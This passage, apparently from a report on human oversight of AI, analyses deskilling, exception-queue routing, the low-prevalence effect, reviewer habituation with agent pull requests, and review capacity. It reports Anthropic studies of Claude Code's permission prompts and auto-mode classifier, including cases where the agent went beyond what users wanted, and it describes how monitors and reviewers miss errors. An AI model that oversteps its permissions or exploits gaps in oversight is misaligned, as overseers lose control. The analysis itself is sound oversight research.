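Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who began using an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the AI arrived.

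They used the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI explained part of it.

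Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so other changes could explain the drop. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. But in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) expects that some differences between the patients remained. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

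Workload is another possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

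Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. This pattern would appear if doctors' skill had dropped and the AI made up for only part of the loss, but also if a heavier workload or a change in patients had affected every examination.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

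| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The drop could therefore disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

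The trial also does not rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change from the first phase to the last includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the size of the Polish drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result an early signal, which seems about right for the evidence as a whole.

Both studies also omit the situation that matters most for the bank, where an officer stops assessing routine loans altogether. The doctors examined every patient themselves, with or without the AI's markings, so they never lost contact with ordinary cases. The studies mainly test whether people come to rely on a tool. The officer might lose more skill than the doctors because she gets less practice.

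### Staff who never learned

An experienced loan officer who has lost some of her skill may regain much of it after a few weeks of working on ordinary files. A recruit who joins after the bank has automated those files has no earlier skill to regain, and he may not notice what he lacks because he has never assessed a loan without a memo to start from.

Companies often automate junior work first. In a column for Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India writes that credit analysts and insurance claims specialists used to develop judgement by doing the work, making mistakes and being corrected. The partner argues that companies now need experienced people to oversee AI but are removing the work that gave people that experience. The column is an opinion piece and gives no data on how many junior posts have changed in this way.

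Some experimental evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

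In the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, although they may have been keener learners to begin with. Participants took the quiz right after a single short session, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a year of working with AI affects a junior developer.

Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to settle the matter. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they had AI, and their rate after its removal didn't differ significantly from their starting rate. Three of the seven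 did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The two fields may differ because of what the AI did. The colonoscopy systems drew attention to a spot on the screen, but the trainee still had to steer the instrument, look at the tissue and decide, whereas the coding assistant could write the answer. If this explanation is right, a recruit could learn a lot from assessing a loan himself and then getting a model's comments, and much less from approving the model's assessment.

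A bank could take years to notice the problem, because its experienced officers would keep the average up. Suppose, using invented figures, that these officers catch 80% of wrong memos, while officers who never assessed loans themselves catch 50%. If a random tenth of the staff leaves each year and the bank fills their places with recruits who have never assessed loans, 41% of the officers will be recruits after five years, and the average catch rate will have fallen to about 68%. A large difference between individual officers can therefore appear as a slow decline in the team. By the time the decline is obvious, the bank will have fewer people left who could train the others.

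### Can people learn to review without doing the work?

One objection is that reviewing is a separate skill. A building inspector can find faulty wiring without having worked as an electrician, and someone who does a job well isn't necessarily good at finding other people's mistakes. Reviewing AI output also requires some knowledge that has little to do with the old job. A model may invent a figure and present it as confidently as the real ones, which an officer who has only worked with human analysts might not expect. The KPMG partner similarly argues that reviewers need training in how a system is likely to fail, as well as knowledge of the field.

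Bainbridge agreed that training could replace some of the lost practice. She thought even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simulators could give operators experience of rare events. But she doubted that classroom teaching would work without practical exercises, because people would understand and remember little of it. Practice in recognising known faults wouldn't be enough to prepare operators for unforeseen ones, which nobody can simulate, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

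The building inspector is a weaker counterexample than he first appears, because he has kept contact with ordinary cases. He has never installed the wiring, but every week he sees ordinary houses, most of them sound, and forms his own view of each. This suggests that a reviewer may not need to produce the work herself as long as she regularly judges normal examples from the evidence and finds out whether she was right.

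A bank could use old files for this. Trainees would assess several hundred past loans without the model's memo and then learn which firms had repaid, so they would get years' worth of feedback in a few weeks. The mix of files would matter. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, participants who started with feedback learned a cautious standard and tended to keep it after the feedback stopped. A trainee who practises mostly on bad loans may likewise start the job with the wrong idea of what is normal.

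Training of this kind is close to doing the old job on past cases, so anyone who proposes it largely accepts that reviewers need practice on ordinary cases. It may also fail to maintain skills that come from producing work rather than reviewing it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI loses her feel for a strategic omission. Someone who has drafted hundreds of contracts knows which clause should come next and may notice if it is missing, whereas a reviewer working from the finished text sees no gap where the clause should be. A checklist can cover the clauses that lawyers already know models tend to leave out. To catch other omissions, the reviewer probably needs to keep drafting some contracts herself.

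## Receiving mainly unusual cases

Once a bank lets a model decide routine loans, its credit officer sees mainly the doubtful ones. A router tests every case and sends those that fail to an exception queue, which she works through.

### How a case gets into the queue

One simple test is the model's own confidence. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a router of this kind for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model scores each photograph from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal). Photographs that score between two cut-offs go to a person, and the model's answer stands for the rest. The researchers searched for the cut-offs that gave the best combined accuracy while keeping the share of photographs sent to people below a limit. The number of photographs people review therefore depends on how much time they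 have as well as on how uncertain the model's answers are.

Other routers use written rules. A finance department might clear every payment that matches an entry in its books to within a few pounds and send the rest to an accountant. Prove AI, which sells AI auditing tools, writes in a blog post that staff usually set such tolerances when a system goes live, to keep the queue manageable, and rarely revisit them. An anomaly detector instead flags cases that look statistically unlike earlier ones.

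Ideally, routing would also depend on how likely the person is to be right. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the best rule is to hand over a case when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the probability the model assigns to its own best answer. If the model assigns 70% to its answer on a loan and the loan officer is right about such loans 80% of the time, the officer should get the case. The paper also cites a finding that language models often give the same wrong answer. Routers that escalate only the cases on which two models disagree would miss these shared errors.

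*Beyond accuracy* suggests how many errors such a router could miss. Eight configurations of GPT-4o sorted 1,199 parliamentary questions by topic. This kind of router would escalate the 291 questions they disagreed about and clear the other 908. On 191 of those 908, all eight configurations chose the same topic and the human coders chose a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, and models from different developers would probably share fewer mistakes.

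The file on an escalated case contains a flag, the officer's verdict and perhaps her notes, while the file on a cleared case records only that it passed the test. An auditor who pulls files from the officer's queue will therefore find them well documented, as Prove AI points out, but will learn little about the cleared cases.

### Errors outside the queue

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases. The router clears 9,500, of which 0.5% are wrong, and escalates 500, of which 20% are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors that reach her.

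| | Cleared | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors before review | 47.5 | 100 | 147.5 |
| Errors stopped | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that get through | 47.5 | 40 | 87.5 |

The reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see, but the whole process stops only 41% of all errors. A perfect reviewer would raise that to only 68%, because nobody looks at the other 47.5 errors.

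Now suppose the error rate among the cleared cases doubles to 1%. Another 47.5 errors get through, and the process catches only 31% of all errors. But the reviewer still receives 500 cases with 100 errors and still catches 60 of them, so neither she nor anyone measuring her work could tell from her queue that the process had got worse.

In the Serengeti data, most of the model's errors were in photographs that the router did not send to human reviewers. It sent them 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The model was 57.7% accurate on those and 97.8% accurate on the rest. If these figures are simple shares of photographs, the model made about 550 errors on the photographs sent to reviewers and about 3,300 on the others. Even perfect reviewers would have caught only about one in seven of the model's errors.

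A small technical choice can also determine whether errors reach the queue. *Beyond accuracy* applied the same review rule to its eight configurations, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the configurations were about equally accurate. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, compare the default configuration with one that reasoned before answering.

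| Configuration | Answers flagged | Answers that differ from the human coding | Of these, number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | about 365 of 1,200 | about 239 |
| Reasoning first | 0.9% | about 378 of 1,200 | about 6 |

A reviewer of the second configuration would have had an almost empty queue, which could easily look like a sign that the model was doing well. The cause may have been how the software extracted the score, since it could read the model's probabilities before the final answer. The result is therefore a poor guide to how reasoning affects confidence, but an organisation could make the same mistake without noticing.

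The queue can also shrink because the cases have changed. If the bank buys a smaller lender whose accounts use different conventions, the old rules may clear files that they should have stopped. The officer gets fewer cases and finishes earlier, just as she would if the model had improved. Prove AI adds that a steady number of later corrections offers little reassurance, because some errors take a long time to surface.

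### What the flag does to judgement

The officer knows that a flagged loan has failed some test. She may examine it more carefully, or she may assume something is wrong and look for evidence of it. In the second case, the flag anchors her judgment even if it comes without a recommendation.

Bondi and colleagues found that telling people the AI had deferred a case could make them more accurate. They showed 198 online participants 80 photographs each, all of which the router had deferred, and varied the accompanying message. Participants judged 61.9% of photographs correctly when the message said only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% when there was no message. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder, although they did not measure how long people took.

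Showing participants the model's prediction made them less accurate on average. When they saw the prediction without being told about the deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the model's correct predictions, so its wrong predictions could change more of their answers.

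In a medical experiment, a flag changed the kind of error people made. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition needed its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI system. The system showed some clinicians all its predictions, while for the others it replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

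| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's mostly wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level. But clinicians missed more needed treatments than when working alone, a statistically significant difference. The overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't significant.

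Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have brought those diagnoses to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose mainly among people who had never used AI at work (from 30% to 43%, compared with 35% to 37% for the others), so experience might reduce the problem. However, the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

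The two experiments conflict on whether a flag helps, perhaps because Bondi and colleagues' participants answered one question per photograph, while the clinicians saw a partial set of predictions. Many real queues resemble the clinical one. For example, a memo might give confident figures for a firm's debts and profits and mark only its cash forecast as uncertain. In both experiments the flag changed people's decisions, so simulations that assume people judge a deferred case like any other can misestimate the combined accuracy of the AI and the reviewer.

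### Cases with little in common

Exceptions are also hard to compare with each other. One loan may be in the queue because the firm is three months old, another because its accounts are in a foreign currency, and a third because someone mistyped a date. Judging the new firm well does little to help the officer judge the others. She also sees few ordinary files to show her how unusual each one is, and her standard can drift as participants' standards did in the dot experiments.

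She also doesn't know how many of the flagged cases should turn out to be wrong. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested how the mix of cases affects judgement. In the study, 226 online participants sorted 150 galaxy images, which a router had deferred, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, while the other two each saw 90% of one kind. Participants weren't told the mix and received no feedback.

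Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common in their queue. They correctly identified about 72% of smooth galaxies when the mix was even, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were, though the difference between 72% and 79% wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the two uneven groups, the longer a participant had repeated an answer, the less likely they were to be right when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the earlier finding that people without feedback try to keep their rate of "yes" answers steady.

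In the 10,000-case example, 400 of the 500 escalated cases are correct, so an officer who expects about half of them to be wrong may object to too many. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of correct and incorrect cases may be uneven. This would take little effort, but they haven't tested whether it works.

### Little evidence where it matters most

Some cases reach reviewers because they contain too little information. The model is unsure about a dark photograph or a firm with one year of accounts, and a person may be unsure for the same reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a related problem in large codebases, where neither the AI agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The reviewer lacks the necessary evidence unless the surrounding software has recorded it.

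Bondi and colleagues' results show how little a person may add in these conditions. When participants did not see the model's prediction, they correctly answered 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Random guessing would have scored 50%, since there were only two possible answers. If the participants' answers counted as verdicts on the model's answers, their catch rate would be 50.5%, their false objection rate 33.7% and their discrimination 0.17.

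These participants were not experts, and the researchers had picked photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Even so, volunteers who labelled a wider set of the photographs were about 96% accurate individually. A bank that measured its officer's catch rate on ordinary loans could greatly overestimate her catch rate on the exceptions.

### Why concentrate attention on exceptions?

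Despite these problems, an exception queue can make very good use of a reviewer's time. In the 10,000-case example, she reads 500 cases and stops 60 errors, or about one for every eight cases. If she read 500 random cases instead, they would contain about seven errors, and she would stop four or five of them.

Reviewing everything would also take a lot of time for little gain. If she read the 9,500 cleared cases too, and still managed to catch 60% of the errors, she would stop another 28.5, or one for every 333 cases. Few people would stay attentive for that long. She could instead use those hours to investigate the flagged cases more thoroughly.

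Routing could save reviewers a lot of time. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their router would leave people about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, which would take at most about 3 hours instead of 302. The 302 hours works out to ten seconds per photograph. With the one second they allow for easy photographs, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, still around ten times as long as with the router. Jarmak notes that review capacity for large codebases was already scarce before AI agents began proposing changes, so reading everything with the same care often isn't possible.

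*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) puts the argument formally. An organisation has a budget of B units of human effort. It leaves a set of cases S to the algorithm and divides the effort among the remaining cases T. The aim is to minimise the total expected loss:

Σ g(x) over cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over cases in T, with Σ kₓ ≤ B

Here g(x) is the loss if the algorithm handles case x alone, and f(x, kₓ) is the loss if a person spends kₓ units of effort on it. Effort should go wherever it reduces the loss most. Giving every case the same amount is rarely best, since the algorithm would have got many of them right anyway.

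People also seem to be bad at this sorting themselves. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, the abstract of a university talk, reports image-classification experiments in which the best results came when the AI handed over the cases it was uncertain about. People could in theory have done even better by passing the right images to the AI, but they misjudged which ones were hard for them, even when they tried to delegate well.

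In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) report the most encouraging experiment. They trained a router to estimate how confident people and the model would each be about an image, and to give people the images on which they had the advantage. Some of the 196 participants classified these images, while others got a random selection. The participants who got the delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied with the task, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Together with the model, they also outperformed either people or the model working alone.

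Part of that gain comes from the router giving people images they were likely to get right. A good router should choose images this way, but this differs from sending people whatever is difficult for the model. The Serengeti router accounted for human accuracy in its cut-offs, but it couldn't predict whether people would do well on a particular photograph.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for exception queues depends mainly on confident errors being rare. In the 10,000-case example, if 1.05% of the cleared cases were wrong, they would contain as many errors as the queue. A model that is 99% accurate on the cases it clears can therefore leave about half of its errors in cases that nobody reviews. One confident mistake on a large loan could also cost more than dozens of doubtful decisions about small ones.

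A router can favour the cases that matter and still leave many of them unreviewed. Pesenti and colleagues tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, in which only about 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods could defer about 10% of all images to reviewers, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax, far more than chance would give. Over half of the pneumothorax images still went unreviewed. The model may have been right about many of these, and only a comparison with the true diagnoses would show how many it missed.

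The argument also assumes that the officer improves the decisions she receives. If she does no better than a coin toss on the model's hardest cases, her effort might do more good on moderately hard ones. Sometimes it is better to combine the model's information with the person's than to hand the case to either one. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the model and the expert each have one of two relevant facts. Whichever of them gets the case is right half the time, so no router can do better than 50%, but a system that combined both facts would. At the bank, the model might have found a pattern in thousands of loans, while the officer has learned something about the owner by telephone.

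Finally, someone other than the reviewer has to check the router. The officer can help the bank reduce false alarms by reporting that many of the files she receives are harmless, but she can't report the bad loans that never reached her. Someone has to examine cleared cases to find those. Prove AI argues that this work is hard to fund because it takes experienced people's time and usually finds nothing. It cites a KPMG survey of just over a thousand senior finance leaders, in which only 29% said their organisations formally track where AI adoption fails.

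A credit officer who reaches her own verdict on all 500 escalated cases is really reviewing them. For the other 9,500, the main human judgement was the choice of threshold, and whoever set it may have been thinking mostly about staffing. If the bank tells its auditor that the officer oversees all 10,000 decisions, she becomes accountable for 9,500 that she had no chance to judge.

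## Long queues and rare errors

The bank could close that gap by making its officers sign every memo. They would see every decision before it went out and stay familiar with ordinary loans. But if the model is wrong 2% of the time, an officer reviews 49 sound memos for every bad one.

### Rare targets in visual search

Most research on this problem uses images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

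People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment in which people searched luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% of the bags did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and American airport screeners also show the effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further examples with skin lesions and road hazards.

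A particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-security game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The bank's 2% may likewise consist of many different mistakes, some of which an officer meets once in several thousand memos. (The players may also have known the rarest items less well, which would explain part of the gap.)

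### A higher bar for objecting

Suppose each memo leaves the officer with some level of suspicion. Bad memos usually look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two overlap, so she needs a bar above which she objects. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, describes her with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is her catch rate, F is her false objection rate, and z converts each into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her sensitivity, d′, is how far apart bad and sound memos look to her. Her criterion, c, is how bad a memo must look before she objects. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive value means she leans towards approving.

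*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much higher bar for reporting one, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in the bar may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

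A higher bar for flagging a memo can by itself account for many misses. The table below shows three officers with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.5), who each review 1,000 memos, 20 of them wrong.

| Bar for objecting | Catch rate | False objection rate | Mistakes in 1,000 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 89% | 10.6% | 106 |
| Higher (c = 0.8) | 67% | 2.0% | 26 |
| Set to make the fewest mistakes (c = 1.56) | 38% | 0.25% | 15 |

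The officer with the highest bar for objecting lets through 12 of the 20 bad memos, yet she makes the fewest mistakes overall because she hardly ever objects to a sound one. Her bar is sensible if a needless objection does as much harm as a missed error, but if a missed error does 49 times as much harm, the neutral bar is best. A bank that judges its officers by how often they are right therefore encourages them to approve too many memos.

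All three officers can tell bad memos from sound ones equally well, but discrimination falls from 0.79 at the neutral bar to 0.38 at the highest. A reviewer with a low figure therefore doesn't necessarily lack skill, and may instead need a different idea of how much harm her mistakes do.

Feedback affects people's threshold for reporting an error here too, as it did in the dot experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after each answer, and in a driving task they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces that give none. A credit officer gets little feedback, and most of it concerns needless objections. If she objects to a sound memo, a colleague may complain the same day, while a bad loan comes to light much later. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues also cite, exaggerated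 feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer. Hearing mainly about needless objections would presumably make the credit officer too reluctant to object.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Telling an officer how much harm a missed error can do could lower her threshold for flagging errors, but it won't help if she has stopped paying attention to the page.

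### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Mistakes in a memo have no typical appearance that a reviewer can look for, so results from studies of people searching images may not apply. Anthropic has published a large experiment closer to the review of AI output. It concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes software on the user's computer and traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file.

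Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers changed only the displayed text, so approving the prompt did no harm.

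Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
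| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six commands that the classifier let through. If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier would have stopped alone.

Testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

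Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their discrimination is unknown. In real use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their discrimination was about 0.11 overall and 0.02 late in a session, when they would have refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than harmless ones.

The 3% also means that users approve 97% of prompts, which proves little because most commands are harmless. Their response to plans is more telling. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently can say no. But a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because she wants something else, and she knows what she wants before she reads it. A shell command gives her less to form an opinion about, and it interrupts her other work. The comparison is a reason to ask people for fewer and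 larger decisions, although it doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

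The experiment has several limits. Testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have clicked through more readily than they would at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether a few testers were always alert or many were alert occasionally. Those who got through 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which is more useful to customers if it interrupts them less. These problems can't easily explain away a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how developers behave on projects they care about.

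The classifier's 89% may not carry over either. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic concedes in the post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

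Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which mode.

Because of these results, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

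The software developer Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier works as a router and has the weakness of any exception queue, since nobody would have seen the commands it missed. But users at least no longer look as if they checked commands they never read.

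### Do reviewers relax, or do the agents improve?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real work on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. AI agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before merging them into the code. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

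| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The rise in approval was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Even at the end, more than half of the reviews neither approved the change nor asked for another version.

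The reviewers may have been right to approve more, because all four main agents received updates during the period. In one of several checks on this explanation, Yu and colleagues estimated separately, for most reviewers, how approval changed with the number of reviews done and with the date. Experience mattered, while the date hardly did. But a reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Reviewers may also learn to give agents clearer instructions, in which case the code they receive would improve as they gain experience.

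Another check compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. Reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests in January and 41.7% in July, while their approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. But approval of the agents' work would also have risen if that work had improved, so the comparison doesn't show whether reviewers approved more of it because it deserved their trust or out of habit.

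Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. An improvement in only one product is unlikely to explain this, but all three may have improved. The size of pull requests stayed flat, so smaller changes were not the reason, but size is a poor measure of quality.

The best evidence for habituation is the fall in comments, which tended to be larger among reviewers whose approval rate rose more (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But reviewers comment mostly on problems, so an equally careful reviewer would also write fewer comments if the code had improved.

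The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so the rise suggests a growing backlog more than slower reading. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. The Claude Code experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. For a similar check on GitHub, researchers would have to plant errors in advance or trace later bugs back to the approved changes.

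### Counting the hours

A reviewer who wants to stay careful may not have the time. She has enough only if the number of items per day, multiplied by the minutes a careful review takes, fits within the hours available.

Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to work through a firm's accounts and reach her own view, and has six hours a day for this work. She can review 18 memos a day, and five officers can review 90. If the model drafts 300 memos a day, the bank needs 100 hours of review and has 30, so officers who sign every memo have six minutes for each. A single reviewer with 300 items a day, the load described in the book on data governance, would have 72 seconds for each in the same six hours.

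The bank's officers can stop reading the accounts without ever deciding to. They skip a few pages on busy days and find that nothing goes wrong, and the log still shows 300 approvals.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition generally:

V × L ≤ C

If V items need review in a given period and each takes L hours to review at the proper depth, the work requires V × L hours. When that exceeds C, the reviewer hours available, reviewers must leave some items unread or examine each less thoroughly. If a share p of the items is wrong and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, they miss V × p × (1 − d) errors. Managers see only the V × p × d errors that reviewers detect.

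An overloaded review can look productive because officers may catch more errors even as their detection rate falls. If 2% of 300 daily memos are wrong and officers detect 80% of the errors, they catch 4.8 a day and miss 1.2. Suppose the volume triples and the detection rate falls to 40%. They now catch 7.2 errors a day, 50% more than before, but miss 10.8, nine times as many.

The best evidence Naito cites comes from experienced patent examiners doing their normal work. When examiners get promoted, they have fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

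The problem gets worse when agents produce the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which activity multiplies with the number of agents and repeated approval requests wear down reviewers' scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets through. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly reports that in its own product, checking each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

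### Limiting what comes in

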